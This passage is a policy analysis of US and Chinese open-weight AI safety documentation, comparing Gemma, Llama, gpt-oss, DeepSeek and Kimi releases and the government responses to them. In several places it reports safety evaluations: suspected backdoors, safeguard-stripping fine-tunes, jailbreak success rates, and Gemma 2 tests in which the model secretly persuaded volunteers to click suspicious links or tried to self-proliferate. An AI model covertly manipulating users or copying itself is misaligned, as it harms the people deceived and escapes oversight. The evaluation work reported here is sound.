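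Lobbyists and officials may speak more frankly in private, and a policymaker who settled for less documentation would have little reason to announce it.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The administration published the plan in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the administration says America needs leading open models "founded on American values", which could become global standards in business and research. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and promises a supportive environment for open models.

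Three of the five recommendations that follow would improve researchers' and start-ups' access to computing power and other resources. The fourth is for a new national research plan, and the fifth would have NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, help smaller businesses adopt open models. None would have developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a model card or explain a release.

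Elsewhere, the plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, in partnership with the companies that make them. A company could cooperate fully with these evaluations without publishing anything.

CAISI has different instructions for Chinese models. It must study whether they repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate. It must also look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, and compare those systems' capabilities with American ones. These instructions help explain why CAISI's reports cover hacking ability and party talking points at such length. The instructions do not require CAISI to check whether a Chinese developer tested its own model, although CAISI noted the lack of such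 results when it assessed GLM-5.2.

In practice, this permissive approach resembles a low documentation floor, because the plan does not discourage an American company from publishing a two-line safety section. But the administration's stated reasons are the benefits of open models and its dislike of regulation, and these would apply even if DeepSeek had published two hundred pages on R1.

The plan also comes close to reversing the baseline argument. The administration reasons that, because America leads in capability, the dangers found in its best models probably preview what adversaries will have later. On that view, testing American models warns the government about future Chinese ones. This is a good reason to ask American developers for more testing, and it gets stronger as Chinese developers publish less.

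### From security to theft

In the statement accompanying CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He used the results to argue that Americans should choose American models, and he did not suggest that American developers could therefore do less.

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the administration's complaints were mostly about how Moonshot had built it. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media the gains came from changes to the model's architecture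 and denied that they came from distillation. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as was adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

An accusation of theft doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It is closest to a contrast, since it presents the Chinese company as the one behaving badly, but it isn't about safety documentation. Moonshot would face the same accusation even if it had published the industry's most thorough safety report, and an American company that built its model honestly could still document its safety very poorly.

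### David Sacks and federal approval

Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The day after K3's launch, he called it concerning that a Chinese model had taken the top spot on a coding leaderboard for the first time. He said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He added that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". The technology site TNW reports that he also blamed state regulations and praised "permissionless innovation", or letting companies launch products without asking the government first.

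Sacks is comparing rules, not the safety documents that the floor argument is about. He objects to the burden and delay of approval. He could have made the same complaint if Moonshot had published a complete set of biology and cyber tests with K3, because Moonshot still would not have needed an American official's permission. A person can object to required approval and still expect companies to publish their tests voluntarily.

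The two arguments are close, though, because anyone who thinks American companies shouldn't face a test that Chinese companies avoid will probably object to a duty to publish for the same reason. Rejecting federal approval would also mean losing tests that officials might have required, but not necessarily losing public information.

Sacks's picture of the competition is also incomplete. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and in October Beijing proposed export licences for the weights of the largest models. According to The Straits Times, China's commerce ministry said the licences were meant to ensure the "safety and controllability" of the technology, and cited the risk that malicious groups could use it to attack critical infrastructure. American developers could fairly complain that the two countries' rules differ, but Chinese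 developers do need permission to operate.

### The dispute over banning Chinese models

K3 also revived an idea from 2025. That year, officials considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, The Week's *AI* reports, citing Axios.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the administration's best move would be to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. For example, the Federal Reserve could issue a bulletin saying that the models might contain backdoors, and banks would then avoid them without a formal ban. Ball later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Sacks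 called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

Ball's example is a contrast argument that doesn't need much evidence. The bulletin would say only that there may be backdoors, and the Manhattan Institute, which worries about the same risk, acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted one. Thin documentation makes such suspicion easier to spread, because a developer that says little about its training data has less to offer in reply. But fuller documentation would not settle the matter, since a developer that had hidden a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose it in the model card.

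Opponents of a ban made two main arguments. A coalition of start-ups wrote to the administration that restricting Chinese models would not stop their spread but would weaken the American companies that use them. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued that what matters is who owns and operates the server on which a model runs, according to Semafor. Her point should reassure a company worried about its data being sent to China, because a downloaded model can run on American hardware. It is less reassuring about hacking or biological weapons, where the danger comes from an attacker running the model on their own machine.

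By November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose it on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

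This would create a new publication duty for the companies that use a model, not for its developer. A traveller would learn that Qwen answered her complaint about a broken boiler, but not whether anyone had tested it for harmful advice. The notice would not cover an American model with equally poor documentation. The aim is to discourage the use of Chinese models, so the proposal belongs with the contrasts.

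The measure that took effect that month, on 19 November, was a Commerce Department rule requiring certain overseas data centres to get permission before remotely providing large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get it. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that if the company lost all its overseas computing, its major releases, now roughly six months apart, could come more than a year apart. Moonshot would then have more time to test each model, but testing also uses computing power, and a company short of it may well cut safety work before it cuts training.

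### Congress

Members of Congress have repeatedly contrasted American and Chinese approaches to AI. At a 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, a speaker warned that China would set the standards for AI if the United States did not, and said that China's approach raised serious concerns about preventing harmful uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. If anything, this is the opposite of citing China as a reason to ask for less, since the speaker presents Chinese standards as something for America to avoid.

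In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to expand the government's AI safety institute, which later became CAISI. They wrote that national security required a better understanding of China's progress in AI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). They treated competition with China as a reason for more testing, though by the government rather than developers.

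The most detailed congressional work is the joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee into American companies' use of Chinese models. It began in April 2026 and ended with a report in November. In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which American customers bought because they were cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace the network equipment. The committees fear that models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

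The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, even a long Chinese safety report would not satisfy them. They also point out that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same is true of American open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to comply with harmful requests because it expected attackers to do the same. A policymaker who regards removable safeguards as a Chinese defect will ask too little of American developers.

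The committees' main remedies are bans and subsidies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also recommend a national open-weight initiative, with public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models, and lawful access to leading American models for training. The shared facilities could improve documentation a good deal, because a small American developer that can't afford its own biology evaluation could run one there. They would help more if the government required developers who use them to publish the results.

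Another bill, which moved forward in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such publicity is useful if it draws on tests like CAISI's, and would be more useful if the government described the risks of American models in the same terms.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, made the clearest complaint about missing publication, and it was against the American government. In August 2026 he wrote to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate content. Khanna (2026) argued that these models were improving quickly and that the government needed to keep studying the problem. CAISI had measured support for the party line in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking but not in the three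 that followed. Khanna's letter concerns propaganda, which has little to do with hacking or biology, but nobody else in this debate asked for test results to be published.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional select committee in December that open models are important to American leadership, and that open and closed AI alike should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* points out that the legislation that might guide such releases does not yet exist. Nvidia's own models would be a good place to start the evaluations, since the company has published no test of a deliberately modified version of any Nemotron surveyed so far.

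### What advisers recommend

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes antitrust protection in return for regular, independently evaluated open releases. The leading American laboratories want the protection so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute argues that many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are too sporadic to plan around. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent.

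This argument by contrast leads to a higher standard than the present one, because most American open models have had no independent evaluation before release. The institute also uses CAISI's DeepSeek study to show that open weights need not mean weak security, since gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. It suggests that the weakness of Chinese models may be deliberate policy, but neglect or a shortage of money would explain the same results.

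The proposal's main difficulty is that a model has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives yet safe enough to publish. The institute admits that the range between these requirements is narrow, and it could disappear. If a Chinese open model were already more dangerous than the evaluators' limit allowed, an American model might be unable to both compete with it and pass. Judging American models against the Chinese one instead would bring back the ratchet. The proposal needs a rule for this situation before the first company signs up.

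Hedlin also wants the United States to lead in open models, but his reasons are more about safety. He thinks American researchers are best placed to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and make safeguards harder to strip out, because they have most of the world's computing capacity and a strong record in safety research. New releases would then spread these methods to other countries. He argues that if America withdrew, businesses and researchers elsewhere would use Chinese models instead.

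He recommends three steps:

- The government would promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
- Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer secure, capable American open models when they buy.
- Leading closed laboratories would consider selling American open-model developers the right to train on their models' outputs, which Chinese companies stand accused of doing without permission.

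The first of these could change documentation quickly. A developer hoping for a share of tens of billions of dollars will run any test the government specifies, and the government could also require publication before the weights come out. The benefit depends largely on what the criteria measure. If they reward a high refusal rate, developers will train models to refuse and attackers will remove the refusals. If they require tests of maliciously fine-tuned copies, developers would produce a kind of result that only OpenAI is known to have published. The safeguards Hedlin hopes for, which nobody could easily remove, are some way off, since a determined attacker can still defeat even the best current defences against tampering.

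Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions on access to powerful AI would achieve much. In an interview with Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, he argues that malicious people elsewhere can get comparable capabilities from models that are already free to download. He is also uneasy about leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

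This is a baseline argument, because it depends on what Chinese models can do. It is strong where a Chinese model already matches the American one, but weaker for the most capable American models, which did much better than Kimi K3 in the simulated attacks that UK AISI and CAISI ran. Keeping the weights of those models private denies attackers capabilities they can't yet get from a downloadable model, if only for some months.

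Stoica's doubt is also about restricting access to models, which a duty to publish safety tests doesn't do. An American company could report how its model performed on virology problems and release the weights the same day. His argument is therefore no reason for thinner documentation, though a company could easily quote it as one.

### The rules that bind American developers

The most important law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a short report by the day they deploy a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and their reports must summarize their assessments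 of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. A large developer of a big enough open model must answer several of the seven questions by the release date. But the law does not specify which tests to run or require a developer to fine-tune a copy for harmful purposes. A smaller model such as Muse Glimmer probably falls below the computing threshold, in which case Meta wrote its card by choice.

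SB 53 also limits developers' use of other AI models as a baseline when they assess catastrophic risk. They can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. For example, a company can disregard an explanation of how to grow a bacterium because a textbook contains it, but not just because Kimi K3 would give the same explanation.

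New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and takes much the same approach to large developers as California's law. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Both laws could face federal opposition, because the administration said in the Action Plan that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations.

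Neither law exempts foreign companies, so a Chinese developer whose model passed the computing threshold could have to write a report. Enforcing that would be harder, because although California's attorney general can sue, a company with no staff or assets in the state may feel little pressure to comply. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, so an American cloud company that only hosts Kimi K3 does not have to write the report that Moonshot left out.

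This gives American companies a real grievance about unequal enforcement. A floor argument is also most likely to appear here, because a lobbyist could say that Californian rules should require no more than Moonshot publishes. The legislature could respond by extending the duty to companies that sell access to a Chinese model in California, which would put pressure on the Chinese developer through its American customers.

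The federal government relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). President Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Five of the six signatories publish the weights of some models, so the accord could affect open releases. An auditor who reports only to a company's board would improve the company's testing but give the public no information. No Chinese company signed.

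The government's voluntary testing programme also leaves out Chinese open-weight models. American developers therefore face requests for access and audits, while CAISI chooses which Chinese models to test and when. The administration has so far accepted this imbalance and has not publicly cited it as a reason to ask American companies for less.

### Talks with Beijing

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls it the China-US AI dialogue. The governments planned another exchange by November.

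Neither part of the agreement covers what developers publish. Governments would use an incident channel to contact each other after something has gone wrong, but safety documentation is most useful before a release. The two governments would also have to decide which incidents count. If someone uses downloaded Chinese weights to attack an American hospital, the developer may not know about it, and Beijing may not consider the attack an incident it should report.

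Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate from a better position if it had powerful open models of its own. Otherwise, shared safety standards would apply only to Chinese models, and Chinese officials could see them as an attempt to hold back their industry. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, three weeks after the summit, weakens that objection. American negotiators could now propose that developers in both countries publish their dangerous-capability results by the time they release the weights, a rule that would cover Meta as well as Moonshot. The two countries would probably find this rule easier to agree on than how dangerous a model must be before its release should be stopped.

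## Has competition with China made American documentation thinner?

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Google has published fewer dangerous-capability results with each new generation of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Meta published very little about Llama 4 that spring and more about Muse Glimmer the following year. Neither company has cited Chinese competition as the reason, and most of the changes have at least one other plausible cause.

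If competition had thinned American documentation, we would expect the same developer's documents to have shrunk after January 2025, especially for models that compete directly with Chinese ones. We would also expect someone at one of these companies to have named competition as the reason. Comparing which tests a developer reported each time is better than comparing length, because a developer can move material to another document.

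### Four generations of Gemma

Google offers the best comparison because it released two generations of Gemma before R1 and two after it, each with a technical report.

In *Gemma* (2024), the first of these reports, Google gave the model's scores on ten public benchmarks, mostly of toxicity and social bias. Google acknowledged that it could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes. It said it might try extended testing or staggered releases as capabilities advanced, but it reported no dangerous-capability tests.

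Later that year Google published a much fuller account in *Gemma 2* (2024). The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, solved 34 of 76 public hacking challenges and 1 of 13 harder ones that Google wrote. Google also tested whether the model could self-proliferate, meaning copy itself onto other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. It finished none of the ten tasks and failed even to install a Bitcoin wallet, though it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps.

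Google then measured persuasion on human volunteers. In one experiment, volunteers thought a chatbot would help them learn new things, while the model secretly tried to make them do something risky. It persuaded 34 per cent to click a suspicious link and 11 per cent to run computer code they could not read. Google published figures for all of these tests, with its Gemini models for comparison. For knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it published only its conclusion that the model knew little.

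Google published the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* in March 2025, about two months after R1 came out. Its safety section dropped the hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion tests and the public benchmarks. Google kept the test of weapons knowledge because the model had improved at science, but again reported only that this knowledge was low. It said it chose a "streamlined set of evaluations" because testing a more capable model thoroughly often provides enough assurance about weaker ones, and that it tries to "balance development speed with targeted safety testing".

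Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the latest generation, contains no dangerous-capability results. Google claims "minimal policy violations" and major improvements in every category of content safety, but gives no figures. The categories aren't quite the same as before, because Google's list of harms covered by its policies now omits the disclosure of personal information and unsound medical advice. Google also dropped its measurements of how much training data the model memorises, which it had published for all three earlier generations. The report usefully adds that Google ran all the tests without safety filters, which is how many people who download the weights will use the model.

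| Question | Gemma (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety section? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal tests? | Toxicity and bias scores | Conclusion, plus ratings by people | Conclusion only | Conclusion only |
| Dangerous-capability tests? | None reported | Hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, with figures; weapons knowledge, conclusion only | Weapons knowledge, conclusion only | None reported |
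| Tests of modified versions? | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Outside review? | Mentions outside experts | None described | None described | None described |
| Explanation of the decision to release? | Yes: little added risk | Yes: little added risk | Yes: little added risk | General statement about benefits and risks |

The table leaves out the question about timing, on which Gemma 4 did badly. Google published the weights on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by an Irish research group. The technical report includes leaderboard positions from 19 June, so it appeared at least eleven weeks after the weights. Readers missed little during the delay, because the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, describes the safety results in almost the same words. But Google had ample time to add figures to the longer report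 and chose not to.

Google may have run more tests than it published. It says Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous evaluations as its closed Gemini models, which could include tests for dangerous capabilities. Thinner documentation also doesn't necessarily mean a less safe model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks with automatically generated prompts succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent against Gemma 4. The experiment was run only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, Gemma 4 resisted the attacks best, despite having the fewest published results. Google's readers could not have noticed the apparent decline between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, because Google described both models' violation rates as low and gave no numbers.

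### Did Google point to Chinese models?

Google was making a marginal-risk argument before R1. In 2024 it wrote that the first Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk, given the larger systems already available. It repeated the claim for Gemma 2, citing larger and more powerful open models, and again for Gemma 3. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe Google's 2024 work on Gemma as estimating harm from refusals, but that work also included the "negligible" argument.

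By March 2025 the larger open models included DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's R1 was the only open model ranked above Gemma 3 on the leaderboard Google printed. But Google did not say which models it had in mind, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would have supported its argument equally well. Google also asserted a capability baseline without measuring it and published no dangerous-capability scores for any competitor's model. The argument was therefore easy to repeat without evidence, and readers could not check it.

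Google dropped the sentence from the Gemma 4 report, which counts against the idea that it now uses Chinese releases as an excuse. In June 2026 the leaderboard ranked seven open models above Gemma 4, all of them Chinese and more than twenty times its size. Google could have argued more easily than ever that Gemma 4 added little to what people could already download.

Google came closest to giving competition as a reason in its phrase about development speed, which it repeated almost word for word for Gemma 4. Companies that hurry usually have rivals, but not necessarily Chinese ones. xAI, OpenAI and Google itself held the top places on the Gemma 3 leaderboard.

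### Meta's three releases

Meta's documentation did not thin steadily. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave refusal figures and described trials in which volunteers attempted hacking challenges and planned fictitious chemical and biological attacks, with and without the model's help. Such trials show more about danger than a multiple-choice test does, because they measure what a person can do with the model.

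Llama 4 followed in April 2025. In July, Özcan and colleagues wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had published no assessment of the model against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. The same month, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta had mentioned tests covering several kinds of weapon but had not given results.

With Muse Glimmer, Meta partly reversed this. The model card explains why the framework didn't apply and gives risk ratings and some test scores, but it lacks the volunteer trials and refusal rates that Meta reported for Llama 3. The full text of the card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*, refers readers to the safety report on the closed Muse Spark for the method behind the tests. The reposted text also has an unfilled "[link]" where the address of the usage policy should be, possibly because Meta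 finished the card in a hurry.

The timing of Llama 4 fits the competition claim. Google and Meta both published thinner safety documentation within about three months of R1. Skipping tests is faster than running them, so a company that felt threatened in January could have cut its plans by March or April. But rivalry with Chinese developers grew stronger over the next year, and Meta released Glimmer during that period, less than a month after Kimi K3. If competition had been the main cause, Meta should have published less about Glimmer than about Llama 4.

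### OpenAI had no earlier document to shrink

OpenAI's previous open-weight language model was GPT-2, from 2019, so there is no recent open release to compare with gpt-oss. If competition made documentation thinner, a company under pressure to publish weights would skimp on the paperwork, and OpenAI did the opposite. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" in publishing weights at all, but he praised the company for testing what attackers could do with them. He said Meta and DeepSeek, by contrast, gave readers a quick evaluation at best. He also quotes David Manheim, who thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible and called that "a very low bar".

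If OpenAI felt pressure, it came partly from rivalry between countries. Sam Altman, its chief executive, welcomed the chance for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". That is a reason to release a model, but it has no bearing on how much to publish about it, and OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing.

### Other explanations

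Google's explanation for the change in 2025 was that a stronger model had already been thoroughly tested. Relying on those tests would save money whether or not DeepSeek existed. But Google also had a stronger model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 62 of the 76 hacking challenges that Gemma 2 attempted, and it tested Gemma 2 anyway. The results also show a limit to relying on a stronger model's tests, because a model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular task. Gemma 2 beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on one test of finding security flaws in code, 72 per cent to 67, and more volunteers wanted to talk to it again. An attacker can also fine-tune an open model to improve it further.

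A weak model needs fewer tests, so differences in capability are a good reason for uneven documentation. That might excuse the short account of Gemma 3, but not Gemma 4's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest models in each generation scored 34.3 per cent for Gemma 2, 42.4 for Gemma 3 and 84.3 for Gemma 4. Google said it tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons because of the model's better performance in science. The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was about five times as large, but Google has published no such test for Gemma 4. Meta found Gemma 4 only 4.5 percentage points behind Kimi K3 in virology, although K3 has about ninety times as many parameters.

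Faster release schedules don't explain the pattern either. Seven months separated the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, and more than a year passed between Gemma 3 and the release of Gemma 4's weights, though a smaller variant, Gemma 3n, came out in between. A rushed launch might explain a thin model card, but it is a weak explanation for a thin technical report finished months later.

Safety frameworks may have had more influence. Once a company has written down which capabilities would worry it, staff have an official reason to skip tests on a model they expect to fall well short. Google cites its framework in the same sentence as development speed, and Meta begins its discussion of Glimmer's risks by saying the model falls outside the company's framework. Companies introduced these policies to make testing more systematic, but the policies may have made testing of open models rarer, because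 those models are weaker than the closed flagships. This explanation fits Google better than Meta, which published more about Glimmer after adopting a new framework than it had about Llama 4.

New laws generally encourage more documentation. California's requirements took effect in January 2026, too late to affect Gemma 3 or Llama 4, and they apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They could still have shaped how Meta wrote about Glimmer, because a large developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to state clearly which models the framework covers. Meta says only that it assessed Glimmer out of prudence.

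European rules have led to a new document for Gemma 4. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 31 July, describes the data used to train the model family. AIAL scored it higher for transparency than for usefulness. The summary doesn't replace the missing safety tests, but it shows how the total amount of documentation can grow while the part about danger shrinks. Staff who once wrote about persuasion tests may now spend their time on regulatory forms, although Google has not said so.

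A change of strategy probably explains most of Meta's record. Meta used to publish the weights of its best models. By August 2026 it had what Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls a two-tier line-up, in which the open Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' index of model capability and the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. A company that sells a closed flagship has to assess it before launch, and can reuse the method and some of the conclusions for a smaller open model. Meta did this for Glimmer, so becoming more cautious about openness may have improved the open model's documentation.

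### Whether, when and on what terms

Competition may have affected decisions to release weights more than the documentation that accompanies them. The clearest example is OpenAI's return to open weights after six years. If Chinese models prompted that release, competition added a well-documented model that attackers can also download, so judging safety by the length of the documentation alone would make the release look like an improvement.

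Meta's timing is harder to interpret. Glimmer was its first open-weight release in sixteen months, according to Artificial Analysis, and Chinese competition was intense during that gap. Meta then released two models in about two months, Glimmer and the far more powerful Muse Spark Open. It gave Artificial Analysis early access to Glimmer to measure its capability, but Glimmer's model card mentions no early access for outside safety testers. A company that expects to be compared with Kimi and Qwen on launch day has an obvious reason to arrange the capability tests first.

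Licences have changed more consistently. Google released Gemma in 2024 under its own terms of use, with a policy prohibiting certain uses, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, Alibaba's usual licence for Qwen. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Meta later used it for the first time with Glimmer. If Chae and colleagues are right that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for restrictions on use, all three companies have given up a legal tool against misuse to offer terms as generous as Alibaba's.

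Use restrictions in licences were a weak safeguard, since an anonymous attacker doesn't worry about licence terms. American customers might have wanted the switch to Apache 2.0 even without Qwen, because their lawyers already know that licence. But three American companies have moved towards the Chinese standard on licensing, and this directly affects safety documentation by turning a list of prohibited uses into advice.

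### What two companies can't settle

Only Google's and Meta's documents can be compared across several generations here, and each company's releases are not independent of one another. Google reused whole sentences from one Gemma report in the next, so a single decision to streamline testing in early 2025 could explain all the later changes. Adding Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA, which also publish open models, would help. But Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published comparisons of their open models with Chinese ones, and even the larger sample would lack an American developer that doesn't compete with Chinese ones, so nobody can check whether documents shrank more where competition was fiercer.

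Published documents also can't show what staff discussed. A manager who cancelled a test because of DeepSeek would be unlikely to write that in a technical report. The phrase about development speed could reflect such a decision, but it could equally reflect a team's wish to finish before the summer. Internal emails, testimony, or dated lists of tests that a company planned and then dropped would be better evidence.

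If competition from Chinese open-weight models were the cause, documentation should have thinned more for American companies' open models than for their closed ones, which compete mainly with one another. A general rush or a change in testing policy would have thinned both. A researcher could make this comparison without inside information by applying the same questions to the documentation for several generations of Google's closed Gemini and open Gemma models, allowing for the fact that Gemini is the stronger model each time.

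### Are Chinese documents growing?

Some Chinese documentation has become fuller. DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 eight months after releasing the weights, Moonshot published a cyber evaluation with Kimi K3, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it worked on safety controls. Moonshot has now published more about K3's hacking ability than Google has about Gemma 4's.

Peer review has the strongest evidence of having caused one of these changes, because DeepSeek is on record as adding safety details in response to *Nature*'s referees. But the referees reviewed only one paper, and no other Chinese open-weight developer is known to have gone through the same process. The review also didn't lead DeepSeek to publish dangerous-capability tests.

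Foreign testing may have influenced Z.ai. In July 2026 CAISI noted in three places that the company had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2, and within weeks Z.ai was describing GLM-5.3's cyber capability in the model card. The timing suggests a link, but GLM-5.3 had also more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation results, which would have alarmed a careful developer even without CAISI's report. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared only four days before the weights were due. Moonshot could hardly have built 36 exploitation tasks, estimated how long experts would need for each and had people check the findings in that time, so its cyber evaluation must have been under way already. CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models could have encouraged it.

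Customers seem to have had less influence. People downloaded R1 more than ten million times before DeepSeek published its safety report, and Chinese models led American ones in downloads over the following year. Banks and hospitals may well ask harder questions in private, and they bring in more income than hobbyists do. But there is no public sign that a Chinese developer lost a contract because its model card was too short.

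The growth also has limits. None of these developers has published a test of its model after hostile fine-tuning, and Z.ai has withdrawn its public list of the flaws GLM-5.3 found. Moonshot has promised another cyber evaluation for its next major release, which will be an early sign of whether the new openness lasts.
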